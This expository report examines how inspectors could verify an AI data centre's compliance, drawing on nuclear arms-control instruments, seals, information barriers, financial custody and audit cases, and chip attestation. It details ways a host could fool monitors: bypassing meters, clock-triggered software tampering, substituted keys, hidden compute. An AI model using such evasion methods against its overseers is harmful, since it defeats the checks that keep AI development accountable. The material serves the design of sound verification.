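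An electronic seal monitors its loop continuously and records when it opens and closes. Without that record, inspectors who visit an unattended instrument every three months and find a broken wire may have to discard everything the instrument has reported since their last visit. If the record is reliable, they can keep the signed data from before the loop opened. But an electronic seal has its own battery, software and keys, so both sides have another instrument to authenticate and certify.

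Specialists disagree about how much to rely on this kind of technology. Tolk and colleagues recommend several layers of active intrusion detection. They say that with adequate active measures, inspectors might need to examine the passive surfaces only when something looks wrong, which would spare the operator many escorted visits. Johnston and Warner tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they treat reliance on complexity and multiple layers as a warning sign of "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little against a capable opponent.

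After studying many hundreds of seals, Johnston and Warner concluded that they typically have serious design flaws and that many sealing programmes are largely for show. They think better seals are possible, given money, time and a willingness to admit the problem. They also see some value in weak measures, which can give inspectors a reason to enter a plant, look around and talk to the staff.

The host and the inspecting party can both seal the same enclosure. The inspecting party's seal should reveal whether the host has opened the device alone, and the host's seal should reveal whether the inspectors have returned to add a transmitter. Each party can replace its own seal at any time, so an intact seal is no evidence that the party who applied it has left the device alone. Each side therefore relies on the seal it supplied, as it does on its own unit in the chain of signing units.

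A broken seal shows that something opened or damaged the loop, but not who did it or whether they touched anything inside. A forklift may have caught the wire, or a technician may have cut it to reach a leaking pipe. Suppose a site has 1,000 seals and 1% break by accident each year. Inspectors will see about ten innocent breaks a year, so a host that needs to open one enclosure can hope that an eleventh will not stand out.

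The agreement should therefore say in advance what happens after a break. A sensible rule would require the host to report it at once, exclude any data that might be affected, and let the inspectors examine the device and measure again. Inspectors can remeasure a canister of plutonium, but once a computer has finished a calculation, there may be nothing left to check except the host's own records.

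An intact seal is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it indicates only that inspectors found no sign of entry through one fastening. Geelhood and colleagues therefore wanted video cameras and radiation sensors at the Mayak plutonium store as well as seals, because overlapping systems give more confidence that nobody has moved a canister or tampered with the measuring equipment.

### Authentic data and true measurements

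*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) separates trust in the data from trust in the equipment that produces them. Signatures help only with the data. Simmons claimed a complete technical solution but acknowledged that it assumes a sound measuring system already exists and that the host can cheat only by forging, changing or resending its output.

A real host has options other than falsifying records. Krass also lists camouflage and decoupling as ways to deceive monitoring instruments. Decoupling means setting off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. The seismometer would measure the weaker shock correctly and sign the result with a valid signature. Similarly, attestation does not cover chips that the host has not declared.

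The borehole was an unusually favourable place for an instrument because the ground that the seismometer measured also surrounded it. The host could not substitute quieter ground, and digging towards the package would shake the sensors. Anderson writes that the assembly was so solid that the seismometers themselves could be relied on to detect most tampering. The designers also planned random inspections.

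Most instruments in a data centre would have no such advantage. A stronger signature would not help a power meter register current in a cable that bypasses it, or help a network tap capture traffic that leaves by another route.

Inspectors have to close this gap with physical checks. They can compare an instrument with one they trust. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes how engineers test a station's seismometer by running it beside a calibrated one. In a data centre, inspectors could trace the cables from the meter to the machines, ask the host to run a known load, and check that the reading rises by the right amount. They would have to repeat this at unpredictable times, because a technician can add a cable the day after an inspection without touching the meter or its seal.

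## Can both sides check the same instrument?

Tracing cables and running known loads test the building around an instrument. To trust what is inside the housing, each side wants to be the last to examine the device alone, but only one can be, as MacArthur and colleagues point out on a slide headed "Who gets it last?"

The United States and Russia faced this problem under New START. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors who wanted to use their own detectors had to send them to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling them while an inspector was present, and it kept them in its own building between uses. The inspectors then did little more than check that the detectors responded to a calibration source. Such light checks were probably tolerable for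 a device that only counted neutrons.

It is harder for both sides to check a machine that measures a real warhead. The host is the last to handle it before the measurement, and the inspectors never get it back because it may then contain secrets. In *Vintage Verification*, Kütt and Glaser (2017) quote a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s and said, "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

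### Joint development

Whether the inspectors or the host drives the design, the other side has to gain confidence in the instrument afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues propose a third arrangement, *joint development*, in which the two sides write the design together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each keeps an identical reference copy. Their procedure has six steps:

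1. The two sides develop the instrument together.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspecting party picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Any that remain go into storage under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspecting party examines the copies it took home in its own laboratory, where it can run any test it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together in the host's facility.
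6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is the last to privately examine the copy of the instrument in use, and the inspectors are the last to privately examine a second copy. If the two copies are identical, what the inspectors learn about theirs also applies to the one in use.

The copies have to stay identical, so someone has to guard them. The host must be sure that nobody has opened the chosen copy since the host certified it. The inspectors must watch that copy from the moment they choose it, and protect the other copies on the journey home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities are poorly understood.

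The joint test in the fifth step is also weaker than it sounds, because the host owns the plutonium used as a test object, and the inspectors could hardly put a sample into the machine without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the detectors' signals and test all the equipment that receives them, but nobody had studied that option in detail.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues point out that a host planning to cheat could still take part in the design work and learn from it. Their paper appears in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop co-sponsored by the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management. They note that nothing can stop the host from running a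 secret parallel project to find weaknesses in the shared design. Joint development therefore gives the inspectors a machine they understand, but the random selection has to deter the host from altering it.

### The odds of random selection

Suppose the host supplies *n* copies and has altered *m* of them. The inspecting party uses one and privately examines *k* others. The chance that it uses an altered copy and finds nothing wrong with the rest is

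(*m*/*n*) × C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n* − 1, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The first part is the chance that the copy in use is an altered one. The second is the chance that all the examined copies then come from the unaltered ones. With ten copies, three of which the inspectors examine, the host faces these odds:

| Copies altered | Altered copy used, none found | Inspectors find an alteration |
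|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83% |

The host does best by altering two copies, which gives it a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance of being caught. In the remaining third of cases, the inspectors happen to use an unaltered copy and find no tampering. If the host tried this at 20 sites, its chance of never being caught would be roughly 2 in 10 million.

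A host that needs to cheat at only one site is more likely to succeed. If it alters a single copy, the formula for its chance of success reduces to 1/*n* however many copies the inspectors examine, although examining more makes them more likely to catch it. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 100 copies, which is reasonable for a circuit board but extravagant for a large machine. The inspectors can reduce the expense by choosing among parts instead of whole instruments.

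The calculation assumes that the examination always finds an alteration. If the inspectors' laboratory cannot detect a particular kind of change, the host can make that change in all ten copies, and the selection gives no protection. If the laboratory is slow, the inspectors may also learn of an alteration only after they have relied on the reading.

### Testing the same device before and after

Vavrek and colleagues suggest a check for cases where the inspectors do get their instrument back. They assume the host can defeat the seals, locks and passwords. Before handing the instrument over, the inspectors run it through a secret, random sequence of settings and record the results. They can vary settings such as the detector's voltage, the measuring time and the date on its clock. When the instrument returns, they run the same sequence again and compare the results.

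Radiation is random, so the two sets of results never match exactly. For each pair of measurements, the method squares the difference between the two counts in each energy channel, divides it by their sum, and averages over 1,024 channels. Chance alone would produce an average close to 1, and a much larger average suggests tampering.

The team tried this on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small computer. In one attack, they left the measuring program untouched and altered a software library it used. If the clock showed the hour of a planned inspection, the altered library duplicated 10% of the detected gamma rays at random, so a warhead could pass with a tenth of its nuclear material missing. Comparing the measuring program with a trusted copy would not have revealed this. The random sequence detected both this attack and a second type of tampering.

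It worked because the clock was one of the settings the inspectors varied. They would probably miss a trigger outside the range they sampled, and an attack that erased itself before the host returned the instrument could leave no trace. If the instrument had measured secret items, the host would also have to agree to return it.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe their work as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to collaborate in this field. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation VERTIC observed the project independently, trace the project to a Norwegian review of earlier British research. The reviewers argued that states without nuclear weapons might distrust a barrier designed only by scientists from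 nuclear-armed states, even if it worked.

Britain and Norway each built a prototype from one joint design. The Atomic Weapons Establishment made the British one, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made the Norwegian one. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made of ordinary commercial parts. The unit showed only a green or red light and then deleted its data.

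The unit was modular. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the parts thoroughly. After a measurement, they could still have checked every module except the one that had processed the data.

The countries tested the prototypes during an exercise in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles to avoid revealing anything about real weapons, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The hosts took several days to dismantle a mock bomb, moving its radioactive part from one sealed container to another. The barrier correctly confirmed the source all four times the inspectors used it, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process.

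Little of that confidence came from the instrument. The host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility, and its staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched. Both teams only pretended to have authenticated and certified the equipment. They also became friendlier as the week went on, which the two governments noted can help build trust but needs managing. The exercise showed that two states could design an instrument together and use it, but it did not test whether inspectors could tell if the host had altered it.

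The barrier also could not show that the object was a bomb. It detected the right kind of material, which a host could put into a dummy. Inspectors call this the *initialisation problem*, and the two countries did not solve it.

In a second exercise, in December 2010, Norwegians acted as the inspectors at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts would not provide plans of the building or discuss how the bomb's container was made. The Norwegians knew every part of the shared instrument, but they did not know enough about the room where it would stand to judge whether the host could fool a detector there, and they failed to produce a suitable inspection strategy.

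The project later moved on to plutonium. In 2012, the team measured samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, and in 2014 it tested an improved analysis on internationally recognised standards. The barrier now tested the plutonium's isotopic ratio against a threshold, as the AVNG did. The team wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to see which would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a complex program called a compiler must translate it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to read but closer to what the processor executes.

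The two governments called the result a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. They had published the method in detail, and researchers at Norwegian institutions, including one that had helped to build the barrier, checked it in *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019). They found discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in the gamma-ray data, and thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Joint design had not prevented these problems, but publishing the method allowed the researchers to find them.

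### Why nobody can prove a circuit clean

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that almost thirty years of research have produced no viable, widely accepted information barrier. The problem extends beyond nuclear detectors, since a review quoted in Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

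Failing to find a flaw in a circuit does little to prove that it has none. Philippe and colleagues describe *hardware Trojans*, malicious changes to a chip that a host could make during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. Joint design makes it harder to tamper with the design, and random selection deals with chips that the host swaps during assembly or shipping. Changes during manufacture are the hardest to detect. A factory can alter the dopants, the traces of impurity that determine how silicon conducts, while the transistors and wiring still look normal. Other Trojans might respond to temperature or to the chip's age, and inspectors may never recreate those conditions in the laboratory.

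Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes a full check, in which both sides would confirm at each stage, from the written requirements to the finished circuit board, that the product does everything they agreed and nothing else. Once they trust a program, they can compare later copies with it bit for bit. But the first time, they have to compare different kinds of things, such as a wiring diagram and a list of requirements. Some doubt is likely to remain, and in many cases the tools for this comparison are still experimental or don't exist.

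### Designs that are easier to check

If nobody can prove that a complex circuit is clean, designers can at least make it as simple as possible. Geelhood and colleagues would omit the operating system, ground unused connectors and remove unused memory, where a host could hide a program. They would also control inputs that look harmless, because a hidden switch might respond to the time between two button presses or to a canister's weight.

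The ban on black boxes is harder to reconcile with other safeguards. MacArthur and colleagues extend the ban to secret keys, but an instrument needs a secret key to sign its readings. Keeping the signing unit separate could solve this by letting both sides inspect everything that takes part in the measurement.

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity further and built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 1970s processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and copied its entire circuit. They argue that nobody designing the chip would have planted a flaw in it to defeat warhead inspections that did not yet exist. With a standard detector, the machine could pick up subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

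That argument applies only to chips that are actually old. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could have a modified one made today, and the inspectors would need to confirm the chip's age or examine it closely. The prototype also needed a modern high-voltage module and a converter to turn the detector's pulses into numbers, and the inspectors would have to check both.

Another approach is to let each side supply the parts it worries about most. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes a way for one side to trust a module that the other provides. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting party supplies the program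 that runs on it. Each side receives the result on its own unit. Both sides still have to examine what the other supplied, since the host may not trust the program and the inspectors may not trust the chips.

Philippe and colleagues would remove the electronics from the detector. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove they hold the same number of marbles without revealing that number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus that number, and Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket. If she is honest, he always counts 100 marbles in each bucket and learns nothing else. If the cups differ, he has at least an even chance of noticing, and over five rounds the chance rises to about 97%.

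One proposed method for checking warheads compares neutron counts. The host would prepare gel-filled detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, with a hidden pattern that cancels out the image of a genuine warhead. The inspectors would choose which set of detectors to use on a known warhead and which on the item in question. If the items match and the host has prepared the detectors properly, both images come out uniform and contain no secret. The inspectors could therefore be the last to examine the detectors in private. When Philippe and colleagues described the method in 2014, they had tested it only in computer simulations, and it still requires a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine.

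### Modern AI accelerators

Nobody can reduce an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models, to minimal functions, because its purpose is to run whatever program its owner chooses. Its designer usually keeps the circuit secret even from the host, so a host willing to disclose it might be unable to. Buying a standard product does not make it neutral either. Under Brotz's rule, equipment counts as coming from whichever side last had sole control of it, and the host has usually held a data centre's accelerators since delivery.

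Random selection carries over more easily, because a large data centre has thousands of identical chips. If a host had altered 1% of 10,000 chips, inspectors who took 300 away would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, though they would still have to recognise it. If the manufacturer had built a hidden function into every chip, comparing chips would not reveal it.

The inspecting party can avoid much of this by measuring the accelerator with a simpler device on the power supply or network cable, instead of using the accelerator itself as the instrument. A power meter could probably use old and simple parts, but a network tap could not. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need a link of about 400 gigabits per second to serve its users. The Apple IIe's processor runs at a million ticks a second, so it would have to handle 50,000 bytes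 in each tick. Turning light in an optical fibre into digital data also takes a complex processor of its own. Cankaya and colleagues therefore look for a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

Instruments of this kind, such as power meters, may be easier for inspectors to check after use than warhead detectors. A power meter never handles model weights or customers' messages, so the host has less reason to keep it. The inspectors could take it home, dismantle it and compare it with identical units, which they can rarely do with a detector that has measured a warhead.

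## What does financial custody show about separating the holder from the reporter?

Arms inspectors take instruments apart largely because they have no third party to ask, whereas financial auditors usually have one. If a company claims to have €10 million in a bank, its auditor can write to the bank, which keeps its own record of the deposit and has to pay the money out on demand. Financial regulators rely on this to enforce the principle that whoever manages a client's money should not be the only source of evidence that it exists. The manager corresponds to the host of the AI system, and the account statement to the monitoring instrument.

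### The American custody rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's portfolios. It adopted a custody rule for them in 1962 and last updated it in 2009, according to its then chairman (Gensler, 2023). The rule applies to advisers that hold clients' money or securities, or have the authority to withdraw them. PolicyRisk (2025), a service that summarises regulations, lists the rule's three main requirements: a qualified custodian, clear statements and a yearly surprise check.

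The adviser must keep the assets with a *qualified custodian*. According to an industry paper on the SEC's website, *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), these custodians include insured banks and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities). The custodian must keep clients' assets apart from the adviser's.

The custodian, not the adviser, sends each client a statement at least once a quarter. The adviser needs only a reasonable basis for believing that this happens, according to the law firm Carlton Fields in *SEC Proposes to Remake Advisers Act Custody Rule for a Modern World*. If the adviser also sends its own statements, it must urge clients to compare the two.

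An independent accountant verifies the assets once a year without warning, on a date the accountant chooses and varies from year to year. An adviser that knew the date could borrow assets for the day of the count. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. The rule exempts some advisers from this examination, including those whose only access to client money is the power to deduct their fees.

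The 2009 version was still in force in early December 2026. Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update February 2026* reports that the SEC had charged two advisers with violating it. The SEC proposed a broader replacement in 2023 but withdrew it in June 2025 after strong industry opposition, according to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*. On 1 October 2026, the SEC proposed new changes, chiefly for crypto assets, with comments due by 7 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*.

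### Madoff's firm wrote its own statements

The FBI arrested Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, on 11 December 2008. In its latest statements, his firm had told clients that they owned about $65 billion. The firm had invented the trades on those statements and used some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals. The clients who lost money had deposited between $17 billion and $20 billion more than they had withdrawn.

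Madoff's firm managed the portfolios, claimed to hold the shares and printed the statements. Because it was a broker-dealer, it could act as qualified custodian for its own clients. Their statements came from a qualified custodian, as the rule required, but that custodian was also their adviser. The firm also chose its auditor, a three-person practice in a New York suburb. The practice's only active accountant later pleaded guilty to fraud.

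The Depository Trust Company, which keeps central accounts for most American shares, had an independent record of Madoff's holdings. In 2006 he gave SEC investigators his firm's account number there. He later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected a single telephone call to expose him, but nobody made it. The inspector general found that the account held only tens of millions of dollars' worth of the relevant shares, while the clients' statements implied billions.

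After the fraud, the SEC tightened the rule for advisers that act as custodian themselves or use an affiliated company. The accountant who conducts their surprise examinations must now be registered with and inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees company auditors in the United States. These advisers also need an annual report on their internal controls. The SEC still allows these arrangements, and the adviser still chooses and pays the accountant.

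### Wirecard's trustees

Wirecard, a German payments company, appeared to have separated the two roles. It said that partner firms in Asia processed payments for it and that trustees held its share of the proceeds in bank accounts, first in Singapore and from late 2019 in the Philippines. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion of this money, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held it said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. On 22 June the company admitted that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

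EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years EY did not ask the Singapore bank directly about the balances, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. When EY checked later documents that appeared to come from the Philippine banks, the banks denied issuing them.

Wirecard had given up custody on paper, but it kept the power to choose the trustee and to influence how evidence reached the auditor. That was enough to defeat the separation, because a trustee who depended on Wirecard was not an independent witness. An AI company that picked its own "neutral" operator for a monitoring device could recreate the same arrangement, even if the contract required the operator to be independent.

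The way the Wirecard case ended is more encouraging for anyone designing an inspection agreement. Wirecard's lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if it failed to publish audited accounts by 19 June. EY's refusal to sign therefore had serious consequences without EY having to prove fraud or persuade a board of governments to act. The IAEA has no comparable mechanism when a host withholds recordings.

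### Controlling the question and the reply

Auditors call a direct enquiry to a bank or customer a *confirmation*. If an auditor gives the company's finance director a letter to post to the bank, and the reply comes back through the same office, the director can send the letter to an accomplice or rewrite the answer. The auditor therefore can't rely on the reply as evidence from the bank, even if the signature looks genuine.

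The American standard for audit confirmations, the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, requires the auditor to control the process. The auditor chooses which balances to ask about, sends the request directly to a verified address at the bank, and receives the reply directly from the bank. The auditor can also look up the balance in the bank's own records, provided the company cannot tamper with the connection. If a commercial platform carries the messages, the auditor must consider whether the company could override the platform's controls.

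The PCAOB adopted the standard in September 2023 for audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The older standard it replaced already required auditors to keep control of the confirmation process. In the Federal Register (2023), the board explained that its inspectors kept finding faults in how auditors used confirmations, and that it had brought enforcement cases against auditors who lost control of the process. Some had accepted electronic replies without checking where they came from.

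This rule did not come from Wirecard's collapse. The American standard did not govern EY's audit in Germany, but international standards also already required auditors to control confirmations. However, auditors under time pressure find it easy to accept a plausible document from a helpful client, and a rule that auditors often break gives less protection than a reader of its text would expect.

An instrument's readings leave a data centre through the host's network, which is the equivalent of the finance director's office. The inspecting party can rely on signed readings sent over that network only if it got the public key from a source other than the host. Otherwise the host could supply the key for a device it had built itself, and that device's false readings would pass the signature check, much as a letter sent to a false address brings back a satisfactory reply.

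### Who pays the checker

An auditor who controls every confirmation letter may still prefer to find no problems, because the company that receives the report also pays for it. AI developers who choose or pay their outside evaluators create the same conflict of interest. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

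Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants could shop around for an auditor, and control plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when measuring properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

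The researchers worked with the regulator to place about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, in a reformed system and left the rest in the existing one. In the reformed system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

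Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as below the legal limit, often only just below it, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did.

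About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reporting.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them, so the reformed system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

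The experiment cannot show which part of the reform had the most effect, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing figures, but the back-checks made that risky. If an auditor faked ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one. The researchers also found evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting in the second year.

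They caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries. AI differs in at least two ways. Few organisations could audit a frontier AI deployment, while Gujarat had more than thirty private audit firms to assign at random and colleges able to repeat their work. A plant also keeps emitting after the auditor leaves, so a second team can measure much the same thing ten days later. To back-check finished AI work, the second team would need a record that the host committed to at the time.

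The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on rotation and the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat had both, and they did not stop auditors from pleasing the plants that hired them.

### When no independent custodian is available

For some new crypto assets, no bank or broker yet offers to act as custodian. The SEC's October 2026 proposal would let an adviser hold the assets itself in such cases, which means holding the secret keys that can transfer them. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) notes that custody services may become available only many months after an asset launches.

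Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a commentary by a self-declared bitcoin holder, describes the conditions. Every quarter, the adviser would have to determine in writing that no qualified custodian was available. Two people would have to authorise each transaction, and an outside accountant would report on the adviser's controls. Each client's assets would be held at separate addresses on the blockchain, the public ledger that records transfers. The client would receive the address and a suggestion to compare the balance.

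Under that last condition, the client can check the figure without asking the adviser or a bank, because anyone can read the ledger. But the ledger shows only that the coins exist at that address, not that the adviser can still move them. A dishonest adviser could point to an address that belongs to someone else. An examiner could test whether the adviser controls the address by asking them to sign a fresh message with its key.

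The SEC also considered giving the client part of the key, so that neither side could move the assets alone. This would have made theft by the adviser harder, but the SEC worried that clients might be careless with their keys, that they might lose them and the assets too, and that needing approval would slow down an adviser who trades often. The proposal would instead bar the adviser from sharing key material with anyone outside the firm. *Bureaucracy Times* objects that the worry about slower trading concerns the adviser's convenience, not the client's safety.

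Sandia's chain of signing units has a similar weakness, because a failure in any unit interrupts the chain, but losing a key would mean losing evidence rather than the asset itself.

### Where a model has no bank

Confirmation works well for bank deposits because the bank has something at stake. A bank that falsely confirms a balance of €1 billion may have to pay it. Its accounts also have to balance, and its regulator inspects them. When a model answers questions inside its developer's data centre, no outside company owes anything that depends on which model answered, and the host's logs may be the only record.

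Some outside companies know part of what happens at the site. The electricity company knows how much power the site used, and a chip manufacturer knows how many processors it delivered. If the developer rents its computing, the provider knows how many machines it supplied and for how long. An inspecting party could follow the same rule as auditors, asking these companies directly and never receiving their replies through the host. The answers would help establish how much computing took place, though a provider with a large investment in the developer would be an unreliable source.

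Customers are the closest thing to a counterparty for the model itself. Each has a copy of its questions and the answers it received, so an auditor could expose altered logs by comparing a random sample of these copies with the host's records. The comparison would not show which model wrote the answers, so someone would still have to rerun a sample. Customers might also object to sharing private conversations. A customer would risk little by giving a false confirmation, so a host could enrol accomplices. It could also invent customers.

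A deeper difference is that Madoff and Wirecard claimed assets that did not exist, while a host that breaks an AI agreement would more often hide something that does, such as a training run or an undeclared model. Confirmation is good at exposing invented assets because the auditor knows which bank to ask. Financial auditors also find hidden items much harder to detect, since a letter to every bank on a company's list will not reveal an account at a bank the company left off.

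The usual remedy is to start from a total that outsiders can confirm and ask the host to account for all of it. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If confirmed work for customers accounts for only 5 million, the host has to explain the other 2.2 million. Some chips may have been idle, and others may have run internal tests for the host's own staff, who are not independent witnesses. The host could also exaggerate how much computing each customer's answer required.

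## Does confidential computing remove the need to trust the data centre's owner?

The chips in a data centre's computers can sign statements about the software they run. Cloud companies already sell this ability as part of *confidential computing*, a set of hardware features that protect data while a computer is processing it.

The commercial purpose of confidential computing is to let customers rent a computer without revealing their data to the company that owns it. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patients' records on a rented machine. Ordinary encryption protects the records in transit and on disk, but the processor has to decrypt them to use them, and the cloud company's administrators could then copy them from memory. A processor with confidential computing encrypts the hospital's part of the memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and stops the cloud company's software from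 reading that part. Engineers call the protected area a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE.

The hospital still needs to check remotely that it has rented such a machine and not an ordinary one. Attestation lets it do this, and is the part of confidential computing that could help an inspecting party.

### How attestation works

The process begins in the factory, where the maker gives each chip its own secret key. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, using the private half of a *root key*, which it keeps secret. Anyone who has the public half can check that a certificate is genuine.

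When the rented machine starts up, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value. In a common scheme, it starts from a fixed value *m*₀ and updates it for each piece of software *c*ᵢ:

*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ᵢ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value, called the *measurement*, depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces loaded. A malicious program that loads third cannot undo its effect on the measurement, because the chip has already hashed it, and nobody can feasibly find further inputs that would bring the value back to the expected one.

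The hospital then sends the machine a random number. The chip creates and signs a report containing this number, the measurement, the version numbers of the chip's internal software and a public key that the hospital's program has just created. The random number prevents the cloud company from passing off an old report as a new one.

Next, the hospital checks the report or asks a verification service to check it. The certificate must lead back to the maker's root key, the signature must be valid, and the measurement must match what the hospital's own software should produce. If all three checks pass, the hospital encrypts the key to the patients' records so that only the program that created the public key can open it. If any check fails, the hospital does not release its data.

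### Processors and accelerators in 2026

Intel and AMD both sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents (Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP). AI accelerators followed, and the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates NVIDIA's first confidential accelerator, the H100, to 2023. It reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI a year later. An NVIDIA accelerator relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so a hospital that rents the accelerator has to trust both NVIDIA and the maker of that processor.

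NVIDIA also uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service that helps data centre operators monitor their chips. A small program on each server collects measurements from the accelerator, which signs them with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root key. The program sends the signed measurements to a verification service that NVIDIA runs. This service compares them with reference values, which NVIDIA generates when it builds the chip's firmware (its built-in software), and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, but offers attestation only for the last two.

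A pass means the chip is genuine and its firmware and configuration are what NVIDIA expects. This is useful to an operator who worries about counterfeits or missed updates. But a pass does not show an inspecting party which model the chip is running, so a chip could pass every day while training a forbidden model.

### Who holds which power

A rented confidential machine divides the powers of ownership as follows:

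| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Designing and building the chip | The chip maker |
| Legal title | The cloud company |
| Physical custody | The cloud company |
| Maintenance and patching | The maker writes and signs updates, and the cloud company installs them |
| Cryptographic keys | The maker holds the root key, and each chip holds its own |
| Seeing the data first | The customer's program inside the protected area |
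| Switching off | The cloud company |

The customer chooses the program and receives a report, which is its only evidence about the machine. The customer therefore relies on the equipment's maker, which acts as the neutral body by vouching for equipment in a building the customer will never visit.

The chip maker has a commercial reason to be honest, since every customer could stop trusting it after one proven false certificate. But the cloud company buys the chips, often by the thousand, and the hospital may never have dealt with the maker. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to worry about a checker paid by the party it checks, although a maker that certifies every chip automatically has fewer chances to do favours than an auditor who writes each report by hand.

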